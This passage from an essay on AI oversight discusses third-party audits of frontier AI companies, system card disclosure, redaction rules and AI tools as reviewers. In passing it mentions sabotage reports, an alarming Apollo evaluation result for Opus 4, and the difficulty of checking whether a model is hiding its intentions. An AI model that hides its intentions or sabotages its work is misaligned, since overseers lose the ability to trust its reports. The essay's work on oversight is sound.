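The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's wider access since October 2026 has several features of AAL-2. The paper assumed heavy investment soon after January 2026 when it set dates for the two highest levels.

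Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse automatically if these change. Illinois requires an audit only once a year, and a company may release several models in that time.

### What auditors can settle and what the public can judge

Auditors with inside access can learn things that readers of public documents can't. The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist read a 120-page document full of statistics and found its conclusions unsupported. The best defence nostalgebraist could offer was that its writers might have had other reasons they hadn't mentioned. An auditor could have asked the writers whether they had such reasons.

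Official auditors of the Swiss voting system missed a flaw that three separate groups found within weeks of reading the code. Two people broke the encryption scheme SIKE because they happened to try an obscure theorem, and no company would have known to hire them. The audit proposal recommends records good enough for another auditor or an oversight body to repeat the work, but that leaves out outside researchers like these.

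Auditors can also have bad incentives. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. They want research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they examine. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which already review AI companies, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. That interest is a reason to look closely at what the proposal would keep private, though it does not make the argument wrong.

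Much of the conflict would disappear if auditors confirmed the facts and let others interpret them. An auditor could confirm that a company tested the version it released, ran 500 trials and recorded three failures. Anyone could then argue about whether three in 500 is low enough and whether the trials resembled real use. This would not work when the facts are too sensitive to publish, because readers would also have to trust the auditor's judgement. Anthropic decided that much of METR's evidence about the speed of its research was too sensitive to publish.

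### Objections to publication and public criticism

Publication can help attackers, particularly in biology, where even the answers to a test may be dangerous. A company can usually withhold the dangerous part and still publish the score, the number of attempts and the limit it had set. Keeping a released model's behavior secret gives less protection, because attackers can query the model as often as they like.

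Secrecy about training methods is more effective, since rivals cannot easily work them out from a model's answers. SB 53 allows companies to redact trade secrets and information that could threaten public safety or security. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a company must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers still cannot tell whether a redaction is necessary, so it would be worthwhile for auditors to check.

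System cards may also get worse as competition grows. Companies will have more secrets to protect and less time between models, and an honest account of a serious risk could bring government intervention. Companies may also let AI systems write the cards before those systems can do it well. But AI could let companies run more tests, and governments are reading the results more closely. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average fell in 2025, but this is only weak evidence that a decline has begun. If cards get worse, careful public criticism becomes more useful, because readers will at least know from it not to rely on the cards.

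Worse, criticism may punish the companies that disclose most. Critics could discuss Apollo's alarming result for Opus 4 because Anthropic had published it. The forum commenter who criticised Anthropic's handling of the test also thought that companies which admitted no such risks were far worse. Companies will learn to write vague system cards if only the frank ones bring bad headlines.

Critics can reduce this effect by asking whether competitors have disclosed the same thing. When Anthropic reports a training mistake, for example, a reviewer can point out which rivals have not said whether they made it too. Simula made a similar comparison between Anthropic's card and those of OpenAI and Google. Legal minimums for disclosure also help because they prevent a company from avoiding criticism by publishing nothing, although a short summary may be enough to comply.

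### AI tools as reviewers

AI tools have already made some outside review much cheaper, as Max Springer's reconstruction of Georgia's ballot order and the attack on HAWK showed.

The factoring records of September 2026 are another example. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number, and researchers measure progress by factoring numbers from a public list. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September, using its Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September, using Claude. The agents adapted existing free software to run on graphics chips.

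AI saved skilled labour here, but the work still needed computing power, and both men worked for companies with idle machines they could use. Factoring also suits AI because the answer is easy to check. Finding the factors of 10,403 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 101 × 103 = 10,403. Nobody has an equally simple way to check the claim that a model is not hiding its intentions.

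AI reviewers should be most useful for the parts of a system card that have checkable answers. They can rerun published tests, recalculate totals, compare a card with its predecessor and look for steps in an argument that do not follow. They will have more trouble judging whether a test resembles real use, and they cannot examine evidence the company has kept private.

Review speed matters because companies release models often. If a company releases a model every eight weeks and a review takes twelve, each review arrives four weeks after the next model. If AI tools halve the review time, the review arrives two weeks before the next release, which may be enough time to fix a test but probably not to retrain a model. The review of DeepMind's safety case took three months of part-time work, so more staff could speed up such reviews even without better tools.

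The companies under review often own the best tools for reviewing their systems. Anthropic's safeguard that lowers a model's performance on some tasks without notifying the user could weaken a review as well as a replication. Reviewers can use models from several companies, or open-weight models that nobody can withdraw or secretly alter, though open-weight models are some months behind the best.

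Criticism that is easy to produce still takes time to answer, as curl's maintainers found. A company that received hundreds of machine-written objections to a safety case might reasonably ignore most of them, including the few that mattered. Outside researchers will have a better chance of a response if they check each objection and send only the ones they are prepared to defend.
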